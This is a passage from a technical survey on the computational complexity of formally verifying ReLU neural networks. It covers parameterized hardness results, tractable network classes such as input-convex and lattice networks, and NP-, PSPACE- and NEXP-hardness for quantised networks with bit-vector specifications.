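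To see why, suppose the output exceeds 5 at some point. Each function is at most 1, so all six must be positive. The penalty functions are positive only if each input is within 1/8 of a vertex name, so the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of the two names. Since all such sums are different integers, the spikes of different edges don't overlap, and the edge function can be positive only if the two vertices are connected. The three vertices therefore form a clique. This argument also covers non-integer inputs. At (2.05, 4, 21), for example, the output is 5.2, and rounding the inputs gives the clique.

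In general, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a clique of the required kind, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. After k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 is subtracted, the output is positive for some input exactly when the graph has such a clique. The network has k inputs and three hidden nodes for each vertex and each edge, which makes 33 hidden nodes in the example. An algorithm that decides positivity in time ρ(d)·N^o(d) would therefore find cliques faster than is possible under the ETH.

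Each hidden node in this network has at most two inputs with nonzero weights, and no number is larger than a polynomial in the size of the graph. Sparse connections and small weights therefore do not make low-dimensional verification FPT.

### Containment of zonotopes

The same theorem settles the complexity of deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another, a geometry question that 2-layer networks without biases encode. A zonotope is a sum of line segments. Given vectors w₁, …, wₘ, it consists of all points t₁w₁ + … + tₘwₘ with every tᵢ between 0 and 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the unit square, and adding (1, 1) gives a hexagon. Control engineers use zonotopes to describe the states a system can reach, and they check safety by testing for this containment.

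A network can be described with zonotopes after rescaling its hidden nodes so that every output weight is 1 or −1. Let P(x) be the sum of max(0, w·x) over the nodes with output weight 1, and Q(x) the same sum over the other nodes, so that the network computes P(x) − Q(x). The vectors w of the two groups define the zonotopes Z⁺ and Z⁻, respectively. P(x) is the largest value of x·y over points y in Z⁺, because x·y is largest when tᵢ = 1 for positive wᵢ·x and tᵢ = 0 otherwise. P(x) therefore measures how far Z⁺ extends in the direction x, and Q(x) does the same for Z⁻.

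If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, it extends no further than Z⁻ in any direction, so the output is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane and pointing away from Z⁻ is an input with positive output. For example, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies inside the unit square, and the matching network max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) never exceeds 0. Extending the segment to (1.2, 1) takes it outside the square and changes the first term to max(0, 1.2x₁ + x₂), so the input (1, 0) gives the output 0.2.

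The clique network's biases have to be removed before the translation applies. To do this, Froese and colleagues add an input y, replace each bias b in the hidden layer with b·y, and replace the output bias b with b·|y|. For y = 1 this is the original network, and other positive values of y only rescale it. A negative y reverses the sign of every hidden bias, but the output at (−x, −1) is still the same as at (x, 1). A hidden node that computes max(0, z) at (x, 1) computes max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z at (−x, −1), and the extra terms −z cancel within every spike because its three nodes have the coefficients 8, −16 and 8 in a penalty function and 4, −8 and 4 in an edge function. For y = 0, all spikes vanish and the output is 0.

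Deciding whether one zonotope is *not* contained in another is therefore W[1]-hard in the dimension d, and under the ETH no algorithm can do it in time ρ(d)·N^o(d). The obvious algorithm uses a linear program to check whether each corner of the first zonotope lies in the second, which is enough to establish containment. It is close to optimal, because a zonotope made of n segments has O(n^(d−1)) corners. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) points out that containment is also a special case of maximising a norm over a zonotope, which gives the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer and positive output weights.

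Unlike the network's maximum, the factor by which Z⁻ must grow to contain Z⁺ can be approximated. For zonotopes centred at the origin, this factor is the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), and *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) cites a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates it within O(√n). The network outputs P(x) − Q(x), which may or may not be positive when the ratio is very close to 1, so an approximate ratio doesn't decide positivity.

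### More layers reach higher levels

Froese and colleagues prove that, for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, positivity for ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension, so the lower bound rises one level in the W-hierarchy with each added layer. The proof is simpler than the one for a single hidden layer because a network with more layers can compute ANDs and ORs directly.

A reduction from Dominating Set illustrates this for ℓ = 3. It numbers the vertices from 1 to n and gives the network k inputs, each representing a vertex. For each pair of input and vertex, the first hidden layer builds a spike that is positive only if the input is within 1/8 of the vertex's number. For each vertex v, the second hidden layer adds the spikes for v and its neighbours and caps the sum at 1. The result is positive only if v is chosen or has a chosen neighbour. The output node adds these n values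 and subtracts n − 1.

Each value is at most 1, so the output can be positive only if all n values are positive, which means that the vertices named by the inputs dominate the graph. For the path 1–2–3–4–5 with k = 2, the input (2, 4) gives every vertex the value 1, so the output is 5 − 4 = 1. With k = 1, the best input is 2, 3 or 4, which covers only three vertices and gives an output of 3 − 4 = −1.

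Each additional hidden layer can evaluate one more level of ANDs or ORs, just as each additional level of large gates increases the weft of a circuit. When ℓ − 1 is even, the reduction starts from formulas without negations, as in Dominating Set. When ℓ − 1 is odd and at least 3, it starts from formulas in which every variable is negated. Choosing the same variable twice would make these formulas easier to satisfy, so the network also checks that all inputs are at least about 1 apart.

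A problem's level in the hierarchy is a poor guide to its running time. For every fixed number of layers, the ETH rules out the same running time, ρ(d)·N^o(d). Showing that the running time must also grow with the number of layers requires letting that number vary.

### One input and many layers

Depth can create many regions even with only one input. The function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it L times gives a sawtooth with 2ᴸ linear pieces, so 20 hidden layers of two nodes each produce about a million pieces. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* notes that the classical proofs of the advantages of depth use such sawtooth networks.

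Froese and colleagues use depth to pack several inputs into one. In the network for Dominating Set, k inputs specify k vertices. If the n vertices are numbered from 0, the k inputs can be written as the digits of a single number in base n. Each of k additional hidden layers then extracts one digit. For the leading digit, a layer adds up n − 1 steep steps, one just below each positive multiple of n^(k−1) up to (n − 1)n^(k−1). The next layer subtracts the digit's contribution and continues with the remainder. With n = 10 and k = 3, the input 472 is past the steps for 100, 200, 300 and 400, so the first digit is 4. The remainders 72 and 2 give the digits 7 and 2.

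A non-integer input can produce meaningless digits, but if the graph has no dominating set of size k, the original network still has no positive output for *any* k real numbers.

The new network has one input and k + 3 layers. For problems at level t of the W-hierarchy, the same method needs k + t + 1 layers. Positivity for networks with a single input is therefore NP-hard, and W[t]-hard for every t when the parameter is the number of layers ℓ. The ETH rules out a running time of ρ(ℓ)·N^o(ℓ). The one-input networks in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* are also NP-hard to verify, but their depth grows with the length of the formula. The depth of the new networks depends only on k and t, as a parameterized reduction requires.

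Fixing the number of inputs therefore does not give a polynomial-time algorithm if the number of layers is unlimited, unless P = NP. This result does not exclude a running time of N^O(ℓ+d), which is much better than N^((ℓ−1)d) when both ℓ and d are large, but a balanced version of the packing does, assuming the ETH. It uses about √k inputs with about √k digits each, instead of one input with k digits. For Dominating Set with k = 100, this gives ten inputs and 13 layers, so ℓ + d is only 23, while (ℓ − 1)d is 120, close to k. An algorithm with running time N^O(ℓ+d) would solve such instances in time n^O(√k), which contradicts the ETH. More generally, no algorithm runs in time ρ(ℓ, d)·N^o((ℓ+d)²), so the product in the exponent of the enumeration algorithm is unavoidable up to a constant factor.

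### Exact level and exponent

The W[ℓ−1]-hardness results are lower bounds, and the known upper bounds are much weaker. For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is in W[P]. Membership in W[P] requires a certificate of at most ρ(d)·log N bits that an algorithm can check in FPT time. Their certificate identifies a region of input space by d + 1 of its corners, and each corner by the d hyperplanes that meet there, after a large box has cut off any unbounded parts. The average of these corners lies inside the region, so running the network on that point shows which nodes are active. Listing the activation pattern directly would take one bit per node, which is too many for W[P]. For 1,000 hidden nodes and three inputs, the corners take about 120 bits instead of 1,000.

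The paper lists membership in W[P] as unknown for networks with two hidden layers, but the same certificate seems to extend to any fixed number of layers. One can name a region of the first hidden layer by its corners, compute the second layer's hyperplanes on that region, name the corners of a smaller region inside it, and so on. The certificate's size grows linearly with the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. Froese and colleagues use the one-dimensional case, where each region is an interval described by two node indices per layer.

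W[P] lies above every level W[t], so this would still leave a wide gap. Nobody knows whether positivity for one hidden layer is in W[t] for any t, or whether it is W[2]-hard. As a first step, the 2026 paper suggests studying a related hierarchy whose circuits have threshold gates, which output "true" when enough of their inputs are true.

The central question is whether positivity for ℓ-layer networks is complete for W[ℓ−1]. If it is, and if the levels of the hierarchy are distinct, then no FPT-time algorithm can turn every ℓ-layer network into an equivalent network with one layer fewer. This would be compatible with *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026), which proves that every ReLU network has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. The theorem concerns which functions shallow networks can represent, and the shallow network could be far larger than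 the deep one or take far longer to find. Completeness would therefore mean that additional layers make networks smaller or faster to find, even though they add no new functions.

The constant in the exponent is also open. The ETH rules out exponents that grow more slowly than d, but it allows a running time of n^(cd) with c below 1. For a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 nodes, c = ½ would reduce 10²⁰ steps to 10¹⁰, which a computer can carry out.

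## Networks that can be verified in polynomial time

With a fixed number of inputs and layers, verification takes polynomial time, but the exponent soon becomes too large for the algorithm to be practical. Other restrictions work better because they remove something the hardness proofs rely on, such as nodes that switch between active and inactive, or weights of both signs. Each restriction either limits the functions a network can compute or increases the number of nodes it needs. For example, networks with one node per layer are easy to verify but can only compute functions with at most three linear pieces.

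### Identity nodes

If every node computes the identity, each node contributes one linear equation, so a single linear program decides reachability. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* uses this to show that verification and local robustness are also in P. If a property requires several inequalities on the outputs, one linear program per inequality checks whether some allowed input violates it. The proof covers the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, which lead to linear constraints. Local robustness is also in P for the Euclidean norm, because the largest value of a·x + b within distance ε of x⁰ is a·x⁰ + b + ε‖a‖₂, where ‖a‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a.

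The reductions from 3-SAT fail here because they must accept the inputs 0 and 1 but reject ½. With identity nodes, the conditions on the outputs are also linear inequalities on the inputs, so any that accept 0 and 1 also accept ½.

These networks cannot even compute the larger of two numbers, because multiplying their weight matrices together gives an equivalent network without hidden layers.

### Few nodes that can switch

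A ReLU node behaves linearly if it is active for all allowed inputs or inactive for all of them. A node is undetermined if its weighted sum is positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others. With k undetermined nodes, there are only 2ᵏ activation patterns to check, each with one linear program. Reachability is therefore FPT in k.

Deciding whether a particular node is undetermined is NP-hard in general, but this doesn't change the result. An algorithm can go through the network layer by layer and compute the largest and smallest weighted sum of each node. This takes two linear programs for every pattern of the undetermined nodes in earlier layers, so at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ per node. Bounds like those of Fast-Lin settle many nodes with less computation, but they can be too loose to show that a node never switches.

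In the earlier robustness example, where inputs lie within 0.3 of (0.8, 0.3), only the first node of the three-node network can switch, so two linear programs are enough. The smallest output in both is 0.5, which confirms that the label "high" is not robust.

Under the ETH, the exponential dependence on k, the number of undetermined hidden nodes, is unavoidable. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the clause-counting network has 4n + 2m hidden nodes. On inputs between 0 and 1, only 2n + m of them are undetermined: max(0, xᵢ − ½) and max(0, ½ − xᵢ) for each variable, and max(0, s − 1) for each clause, where s is the clause sum. A verification algorithm that ran in 2^o(k)·poly(N) time would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n+m) time, which the ETH rules out.

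This restriction applies to a network and a specification together. The network's function can have at most 2ᵏ linear pieces on the allowed inputs but is unrestricted elsewhere. The value of k also depends on how the network represents its function, and the Relusplitter benchmark increases k without changing the function. Froese and colleagues consider it unclear which structural assumptions networks trained on real data satisfy. They suggest building verifiability into the training or the architecture instead.

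### Input-convex networks

One such architecture is the input-convex network, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. The first-layer weights and all biases can have either sign. The output is a convex function of the input. This is because ReLU is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a nonnegative combination of convex functions gives another convex function.

Proving that the output is at least t on all allowed inputs takes one linear program, whatever the depth. The program replaces the equation y = max(0, z) at each hidden node with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, then minimises the output. The inequalities allow y to exceed max(0, z), but raising a hidden value can never lower the output, because all later weights are nonnegative, so the program still finds the true minimum.

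For example, when x₂ ≥ 0, the larger of x₁ and x₂ equals max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂), which is an input-convex network. In the first worked example, we needed two cases to determine by hand whether this maximum can be at most 2/5 when x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. A linear program gives the minimum, ½, directly by minimising y₁ + y₂ subject to those input constraints and y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x₂.

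Proving that the output is *at most* t means maximising a convex function, which is hard. Consider

f(x) = |a₁·x| + … + |aₘ·x|.

The function f(x) = Σₖ |aₖ·x| is an input-convex network with one hidden layer, since |a·x| = max(0, a·x) + max(0, −a·x). For any graph, the vectors aₖ can be chosen so that f has one term |xᵢ − xⱼ| for each edge. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, f reaches its maximum at a corner of the box because it is convex. At a corner, f counts the edges between the vertices with value 1 and those with value 0. Its maximum is therefore the largest number of edges between the two groups over all ways of splitting the vertices in two, which is NP-hard to compute. For a triangle, the minimum of f is 0 and the maximum is 2.

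Deciding whether the output is at most t is thus coNP-complete. Geometrically, the hard problem is to maximise the ℓ₁ norm over a zonotope. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* credits Bodlaender and colleagues with proving this problem NP-hard in 1990.

The earlier reductions needed negative weights to keep inputs such as ½ from counting as solutions. Maximising a convex function makes this unnecessary, because the maximum over a box is always reached at some corner. When minimising, the output at the midpoint of two inputs is never higher than the larger of their two outputs, so a convex network that accepts both 0 and 1 must also accept ½.

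For a single-output classifier that predicts "high" if f(x) > t and "low" otherwise, this asymmetry means that one linear program decides whether a "high" label is robust, but deciding whether a "low" label is robust is coNP-complete. The advantage for "high" labels disappears with one output per class, because comparing two classes means studying the difference between two convex functions, and every 2-layer ReLU network computes such a difference.

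Having few inputs helps more with these networks than with general ones. If the specification restricts the d inputs to a box, evaluating the network at the box's 2ᵈ corners gives the exact maximum, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d. With five inputs, this takes 32 evaluations, regardless of depth. Regions defined by other linear constraints can have many more corners.

An input-convex network can compute only convex functions. The inputs with output at most t form a convex set, so the network cannot give low scores in two separate regions and high scores between them. An input-convex ReLU network also never outputs less than its output bias, because its hidden values are nonnegative. Adding a linear function of the input to the output removes this lower bound, and the linear program still works. Froese and colleagues also consider "maxout" nodes, which output the larger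 of two weighted sums. Input-convex maxout networks can compute more functions than input-convex ReLU networks.

Some networks compute a convex function despite having negative weights. For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues describe a polynomial-time test that groups the nodes that switch at the same hyperplane and checks whether each group's total contribution is convex. In the original three-node network, the second and third nodes both switch at x₂ = 0. Their total contribution is x₂, which is linear, so the negative weight does not break convexity. With two hidden layers, deciding whether a network computes a convex function is W[1]-hard in the input dimension.

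### The Lipschitz constant of a convex network

Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant (the maximum slope) of an input-convex network of any depth takes polynomial time for the ℓ₁ norm and 2ᵈ·poly(N) time for the ℓ∞ norm.

Setting all biases to 0 gives a network f₀ with the same Lipschitz constant as the original. For any vector c, f₀(c) is the largest value of c·g over all gradients g of the original network. In the ℓ₁ norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute coordinate of any gradient, so it equals the largest value of f₀ at the 2d points with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0. In the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest sum of absolute coordinates of any gradient, which equals the largest value of f₀ at the 2ᵈ points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Froese and colleagues solve a linear program for each point, but evaluating f₀ at the point gives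 the same number.

For the triangle network |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|, the point (1, 0, 0) gives the ℓ₁ constant 2, and (1, −1, −1) gives the ℓ∞ constant 4. Any graph defines a similar network with one term |xᵢ − xⱼ| per edge. Its ℓ∞ constant is twice the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the vertices are split in two, so computing it is NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow.

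The problem is harder for the Euclidean norm. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in d. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, no biases, output weights all equal to 1, and at most nine nonzero weights per hidden node.

The reduction has to encode a choice among many candidates without negative output weights. It uses a polygon inscribed in a circle. The polygon's corners are all equally far from the centre, and every other point of the polygon is closer, so two coordinates can represent any number of candidates. In the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, the "circle" is a square, and all points on one side of it are equally far from the centre, so the norm cannot single out more than four corners.

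For every fixed ε, the known FPT algorithms still approximate this constant within a factor 1 + ε. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also show that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm does so in time g(d)·poly(N, 1/ε), even for convex networks.

### Two-level lattice networks

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* studies another restricted architecture, the two-level lattice network. The network computes N affine functions of the input, called local functions. It then takes the minimum over each of M groups of these functions and outputs the largest minimum. ReLU nodes can compute both the minima and the maximum.

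The verification algorithm again enumerates regions. The regions are bounded by the hyperplanes where two local functions are equal, and there are at most N(N − 1)/2 of these hyperplanes. Within each region, the order of the local functions is fixed, so a few comparisons identify the one that gives the output. For a fixed number d of inputs and one output, the running time is at most proportional to M·N^(2d+3) times the time needed to solve a linear program. The exponent does not grow with the number of layers, because the layers that compute minima and maxima can switch from one local function to another only where the two are equal.

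For a network with a single output, one direction of verification, checking whether the output can exceed a threshold t, is much easier than this bound suggests. The output exceeds t at an input exactly when all local functions in at least one group exceed t at that input. Solving one linear program per group determines whether such an input exists, for any number of input variables.

The opposite direction is hard because it can encode 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a group containing 1 − xᵢ for each literal Xᵢ and xᵢ for each literal ¬Xᵢ. The output is below ½ exactly when rounding the inputs makes at least one literal in every clause true. For (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃), the output is 0 at the satisfying input (1, 1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1, 1).

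| Form of the network | Is the output always at least t? | Is the output always at most t? |
|---|---|---|
| Input-convex | One linear program | coNP-complete |
| Two-level lattice | coNP-complete | One linear program per group |
| Maximum of a list of affine functions | One linear program | One linear program per function |

The last form is a lattice network with one local function per group. It can represent every convex piecewise-linear function, and both questions are easy to answer for it, but its list of affine functions can be very long. For example, the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of ten inputs needs 90 hidden nodes as an input-convex network, but 3,628,800 affine functions as a list, one for each possible order of the inputs.

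Lattice networks can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function, but they can also be very large. The sawtooth network with 20 hidden layers of two nodes has about a million linear pieces, each a different affine function, and a lattice network needs a local function for each. The theorem's time bound is polynomial in the size of the lattice network, which can be exponentially larger than the deep network it replaces. For other functions, a lattice network can save space because it needs only one copy of a local function that applies in several separate regions.

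The paper tests the algorithm on random networks with two inputs, one output and between 8 and 64 local functions. With 64 local functions, there are 2,016 dividing lines and up to 2,033,137 regions. The time to enumerate the regions grew almost exactly in proportion to their number. In a second test, the networks controlled random linear systems, and the algorithm checked whether a system starting in a given region stays there. None of the systems did, so the algorithm usually stopped early at a counterexample, and these running times don't show how long a proof of safety takes. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) continues this work on controlled linear systems.

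### Networks that resemble trees

Many NP-hard graph problems become easy on graphs that resemble trees. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a single cycle has treewidth 2. The graph of a neural network consists of its nodes, including the inputs, and its connections with nonzero weights.

If a network has one output and its graph is a tree, every node except the output feeds exactly one later node, so the values entering a node depend on separate inputs. When the specification is a box, adding up intervals gives the exact range of every weighted sum, and a single pass through the network solves the reachability problem. The 3-SAT reductions fail for these networks because a variable cannot feed two clauses. But the output is monotone in each input, so such a network cannot even compute |x|.

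At treewidth 2, reachability is already NP-hard. This follows from a reduction from Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive integers a₁, …, aₙ add up to a target B. Let each xᵢ range from 0 to 1, write s = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, and let the network compute

y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| + s − B − 2·max(0, s − B).

The last three terms equal −|s − B|, so y is at most n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers add up to B. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 with target 8, the input (1, 1, 0) gives y = 3/2. With target 7, no subset has the right sum, so y stays below 3/2. For instance, (1, 0.8, 0) gives 1.3.

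The network has one hidden layer with three nodes per variable, two for the distance and one to pass on xᵢ, plus a shared node for max(0, s − B). The parts of the network for different variables are connected only through the shared node and the output, so the treewidth is 2. Therefore, unless P = NP, low treewidth alone does not make verification tractable.

This reduction needs long numbers, because Subset Sum can be solved in polynomial time when the integers are small. Treewidth might be more useful for quantised networks, whose numbers have limited length. In *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026) consider treewidth as a parameter for training quantised networks, which is a different problem from verifying them.

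## Quantised networks and where PSPACE-hardness comes from

The theorems so far assume exact arithmetic. A quantised network uses numbers of finite width, with rounding and overflow. Engineers often use very few bits per number to save computation. Tesla's Autopilot hardware, for example, runs 8-bit networks. Quantisation alone leaves reachability NP-complete. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard when the instance gives the number width in binary and the specification refers to individual bits.

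### Rounding and overflow

A fixed-point arithmetic with b bits, f of them after the binary point, contains the numbers n/2ᶠ for all integers n from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) define each operation as the exact operation followed by a rounding rule and an overflow rule. Overflow rules include saturation, which replaces a number outside the range with the nearest limit, and wraparound, which drops the excess leading bits. A floating-point number has the form ±(1 + k/2ᵖ)·2ᴱ, with p bits for k and e bits for the exponent E, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size.

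Overflow can break a property that holds over the reals. The three-node network from the first section computes the larger of its two inputs, so x₁ ≥ 5 implies y ≥ 5. In 4-bit integers, which range from −8 to 7, the input (7, −8) violates this property. In exact arithmetic, the first node would receive 15 and the third 8. With saturation, both receive 7, and the output is 7 − 7 = 0. With wraparound, they receive −1 and −8, so both are inactive and the output is 0.

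Rounding can do the same. Consider the network

y = max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x/3),

which outputs 0 for every real x. With f = 4, the weight 1/3 becomes 5/16. At x = 8, the second node has the value 5/2, so y = 8 − 15/2 = ½. The property "y ≤ ¼ whenever x is between 0 and 8" therefore holds over the reals and fails in this arithmetic.

Such failures also occur outside constructed examples. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found adversarial examples for the floating-point version of a network that a verifier had proved robust over the reals. Henzinger et al. also cite networks found in practice for which the verification result depends on the number of bits.

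### Linear specifications

Rounding turns each linear piece of a ReLU into a staircase, so fixing an activation pattern no longer reduces the problem to a linear program. But the input itself can serve as a certificate. In exact arithmetic, this required a separate proof that some solution has few digits, whereas in b-bit arithmetic every coordinate has b bits. If the weights are stored in the same arithmetic, an input coordinate has no more bits than a weight, and running the network takes polynomial time. Reachability for quantised networks with linear specifications is therefore in NP. Alsmann and colleagues prove NP-hardness with the familiar reduction from 3-SAT, which needs only the constants 0, ½ and 1 and about log₂ m bits before the binary point for m clauses.

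Reachability for networks whose nodes all compute the identity is in P over the reals but NP-hard in 4-bit integer arithmetic. The reduction from 3-SAT gives each variable an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each clause an output that adds up the values of its literals, xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. Every output must be at least 1. Over the reals, setting every input to ½ meets these constraints for any formula. In integer arithmetic each input must be 0 or 1, so a solution is a satisfying assignment.

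### Bit-vector specifications

A bit-vector is a fixed-length string of bits, such as 0110. The specifications that Henzinger and colleagues use combine bit-vectors with the bitwise operations AND, OR and NOT, compare the results for equality, and join these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the condition (y AND 0001) = 0000 requires the last bit of y to be 0, so it holds exactly when y, read as an integer, is even. No list of linear inequalities can express this, because any list satisfied by 2 and 4 is also satisfied by 3.

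The specification can still express linear conditions if the network is extended. To state that a weighted sum of outputs is at least 0, Henzinger and colleagues add an output node that computes the sum and shifts out every bit except the sign bit. The specification then compares that bit with 0.

When a network is stored in the same arithmetic used to run it, the problem remains NP-complete with the richer language. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess the input, run the network and evaluate the two formulas in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even without a network, because a bit-vector formula on 1-bit words is an ordinary Boolean formula.

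### Words of exponential length

If the instance instead states the width as a number, separately from the weights, a width of one million takes only 20 binary digits. In *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2015) give a 217-byte formula about million-bit words that a standard solver expands into a 129-megabyte circuit. In general, a width written with k + 1 binary digits can describe words of 2ᵏ bits, enough to hold the truth table of a function of k variables.

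Henzinger and colleagues use such words to prove that verification with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. They start from quantified Boolean formulas, in which every variable is bound by "for all" or "there is". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete.

The reduction represents each variable by a word with one bit per assignment of the "for all" variables, so a single bitwise comparison checks all assignments at once. For example, if the prefix is "for all u₁ there is an e such that for all u₂" and the assignments of (u₁, u₂) are listed in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), then the word for u₁ is 0101 and the word for u₂ is 0011. Since e may depend on u₁ but not on u₂, its word must repeat a block of two bits. The word 1010 does so and satisfies the condition "e differs from u₁". The condition "e differs from u₂" would require 1100, which does not repeat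 a block, so the quantified formula with this condition is false.

With k "for all" variables, the words have 2ᵏ bits, too many to write out in the specification, so the network has to construct patterns such as 010101… and make the blocks of e repeat. In Henzinger and colleagues' model, a node computes its weighted sum, shifts the result right by s places and clips it to the allowed range. Because s is written in binary, one node can shift a word by exponentially many places, and a few layers can copy a block across the whole word.

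### What the network adds to the logic

The PSPACE-hardness doesn't come from bit-vector formulas alone. *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding* (Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, 2013) classifies the complexity of satisfiability by the operations a formula may use when its bit widths are written in binary. Problems in NEXP may have exponentially long certificates.

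| Allowed operations | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Bitwise operations and equality | NP-complete |
| The same, plus shift by one place or addition | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, plus shift by any constant | NEXP-complete |

Without shifts, each bit position is independent of the others. Words can therefore be shortened without changing the truth value of any equality, as long as we keep one position where the two sides differ for each equality that fails. A formula with ten equalities needs words of at most ten bits, once we have handled any long constants. A shift by one place links neighbouring positions, so words can no longer be shortened this way. Longer shifts link distant positions directly.

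A network can perform these missing operations, including, in Henzinger and colleagues' model, the strongest of them, shift by any constant. Each input word and each shifted copy can be an output, so a network with a bit-vector specification can express every formula in the last row of the table. *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* (Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere, 2012) had already proved that satisfiability for these formulas is NEXP-hard, so Henzinger and colleagues' problem is NEXP-hard too, not just PSPACE-hard. They observe that it lies in NEXP, so it is NEXP-complete, which closes a gap they left open.

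### Five reachability problems

Alsmann and colleagues object to the common reading of the 2020 result as a theorem about quantised networks in general. They distinguish three settings: a rational network in exact arithmetic, a quantised network whose weights are stored in a finite-width arithmetic, and a rational network paired with an arithmetic to run it in. The third setting covers a network trained elsewhere and delivered with a recommended width. The table lists the bounds they state.

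| Network | Specification | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, exact arithmetic | Linear | NP-complete |
| Already quantised | Linear | NP-complete |
| Already quantised | Bit-vector | NP-complete |
| Rational, with an arithmetic in the instance | Linear | NP-complete, if quantising takes polynomial time |
| Rational, with an arithmetic in the instance | Bit-vector | Fixed-point: PSPACE-complete |
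| | | Floating-point, constant exponent width: PSPACE-complete |
| | | Floating-point in general: PSPACE-hard and in NEXP |

If the widths are written in unary, a width of 64 takes 64 symbols, so a guessed input has polynomial length and all five problems are in NP. The rows where the arithmetic is part of the instance are interesting only when the widths are written in binary.

Alsmann and colleagues take the PSPACE lower bound from Henzinger and colleagues, but the two models differ. A rational network has no separate shift amounts, and a weight that shifts a word by 2ⁱ places would need a denominator with 2ⁱ + 1 binary digits. The lower bound still holds because the proof by Fröhlich and colleagues needs only shifts by one place. A weight of ½ performs such a shift, since halving a word whose last bit is 0 moves every bit one place to the right.

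The proof builds the long patterns by counting. In the words 0101 and 0011, the columns 00, 10, 01 and 11 represent the numbers 0 to 3, with the first word holding the lowest digit. We can express the condition that each column is one more than the column before it using only one shift by a single place, and this condition determines the words completely.

For the upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues build an automaton that reads the input and output words one bit at a time, starting with the last bit, without storing a whole word. Its state holds the current position, the carry of each weighted sum, information for rounding, and a guess of which nodes are active. It also records whether the two sides of each equality in the specification have agreed so far. The automaton checks its guess against the sign bits, which it reads last. It has exponentially many states, but each has a short description,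 and deciding whether such an automaton accepts any word is in PSPACE.

This argument works for weights with short binary expansions, such as ½ or 5/8. It has a gap for weights such as 1/3, because the paper's bound on the carries does not account for the f digits that 1/3 has after quantisation. For example, with f = 4, the two-node network above maps 8 to ½, so the word 10000000 becomes 00001000, a shift by four places. For any even f, the network shifts a word by f places if the word's last f bits are 0. When f is exponentially large, an automaton that reads bit by bit would have to remember f bits.

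The fixed-point problem may therefore be harder than PSPACE when such weights are allowed. Shifts by 1 and by f let a specification treat a long word as a grid with rows of f bits and compare each cell with its horizontal and vertical neighbours. Deciding whether an exponentially large grid can be filled under such local rules is a standard source of NEXP-hardness.

The NP-completeness result for linear specifications needs similar care. The proof assumes that quantising the network takes polynomial time, but writing 1/3 to f digits takes exponential time if f is given in binary. The proof also relies on the theorem that solvable linear programs have short solutions, but that theorem doesn't account for rounding. In the two-node network, for example, an output of at least ½ requires x to be at least about 2ᶠ⁻¹, a number with f digits. NP-completeness therefore holds for unary widths, but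 proving membership in NP for binary widths would need a different certificate.

Floating-point addition causes another difficulty, because the computer must first shift the smaller number to align it with the larger, by as many places as their exponents differ. If the exponent width is constant, this shift is bounded and the automaton can store the bits it needs. Otherwise the shift can be exponentially long. Guessing the whole input still gives an upper bound of NEXP, but Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the problem is NEXP-complete.

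### The cause of the jump

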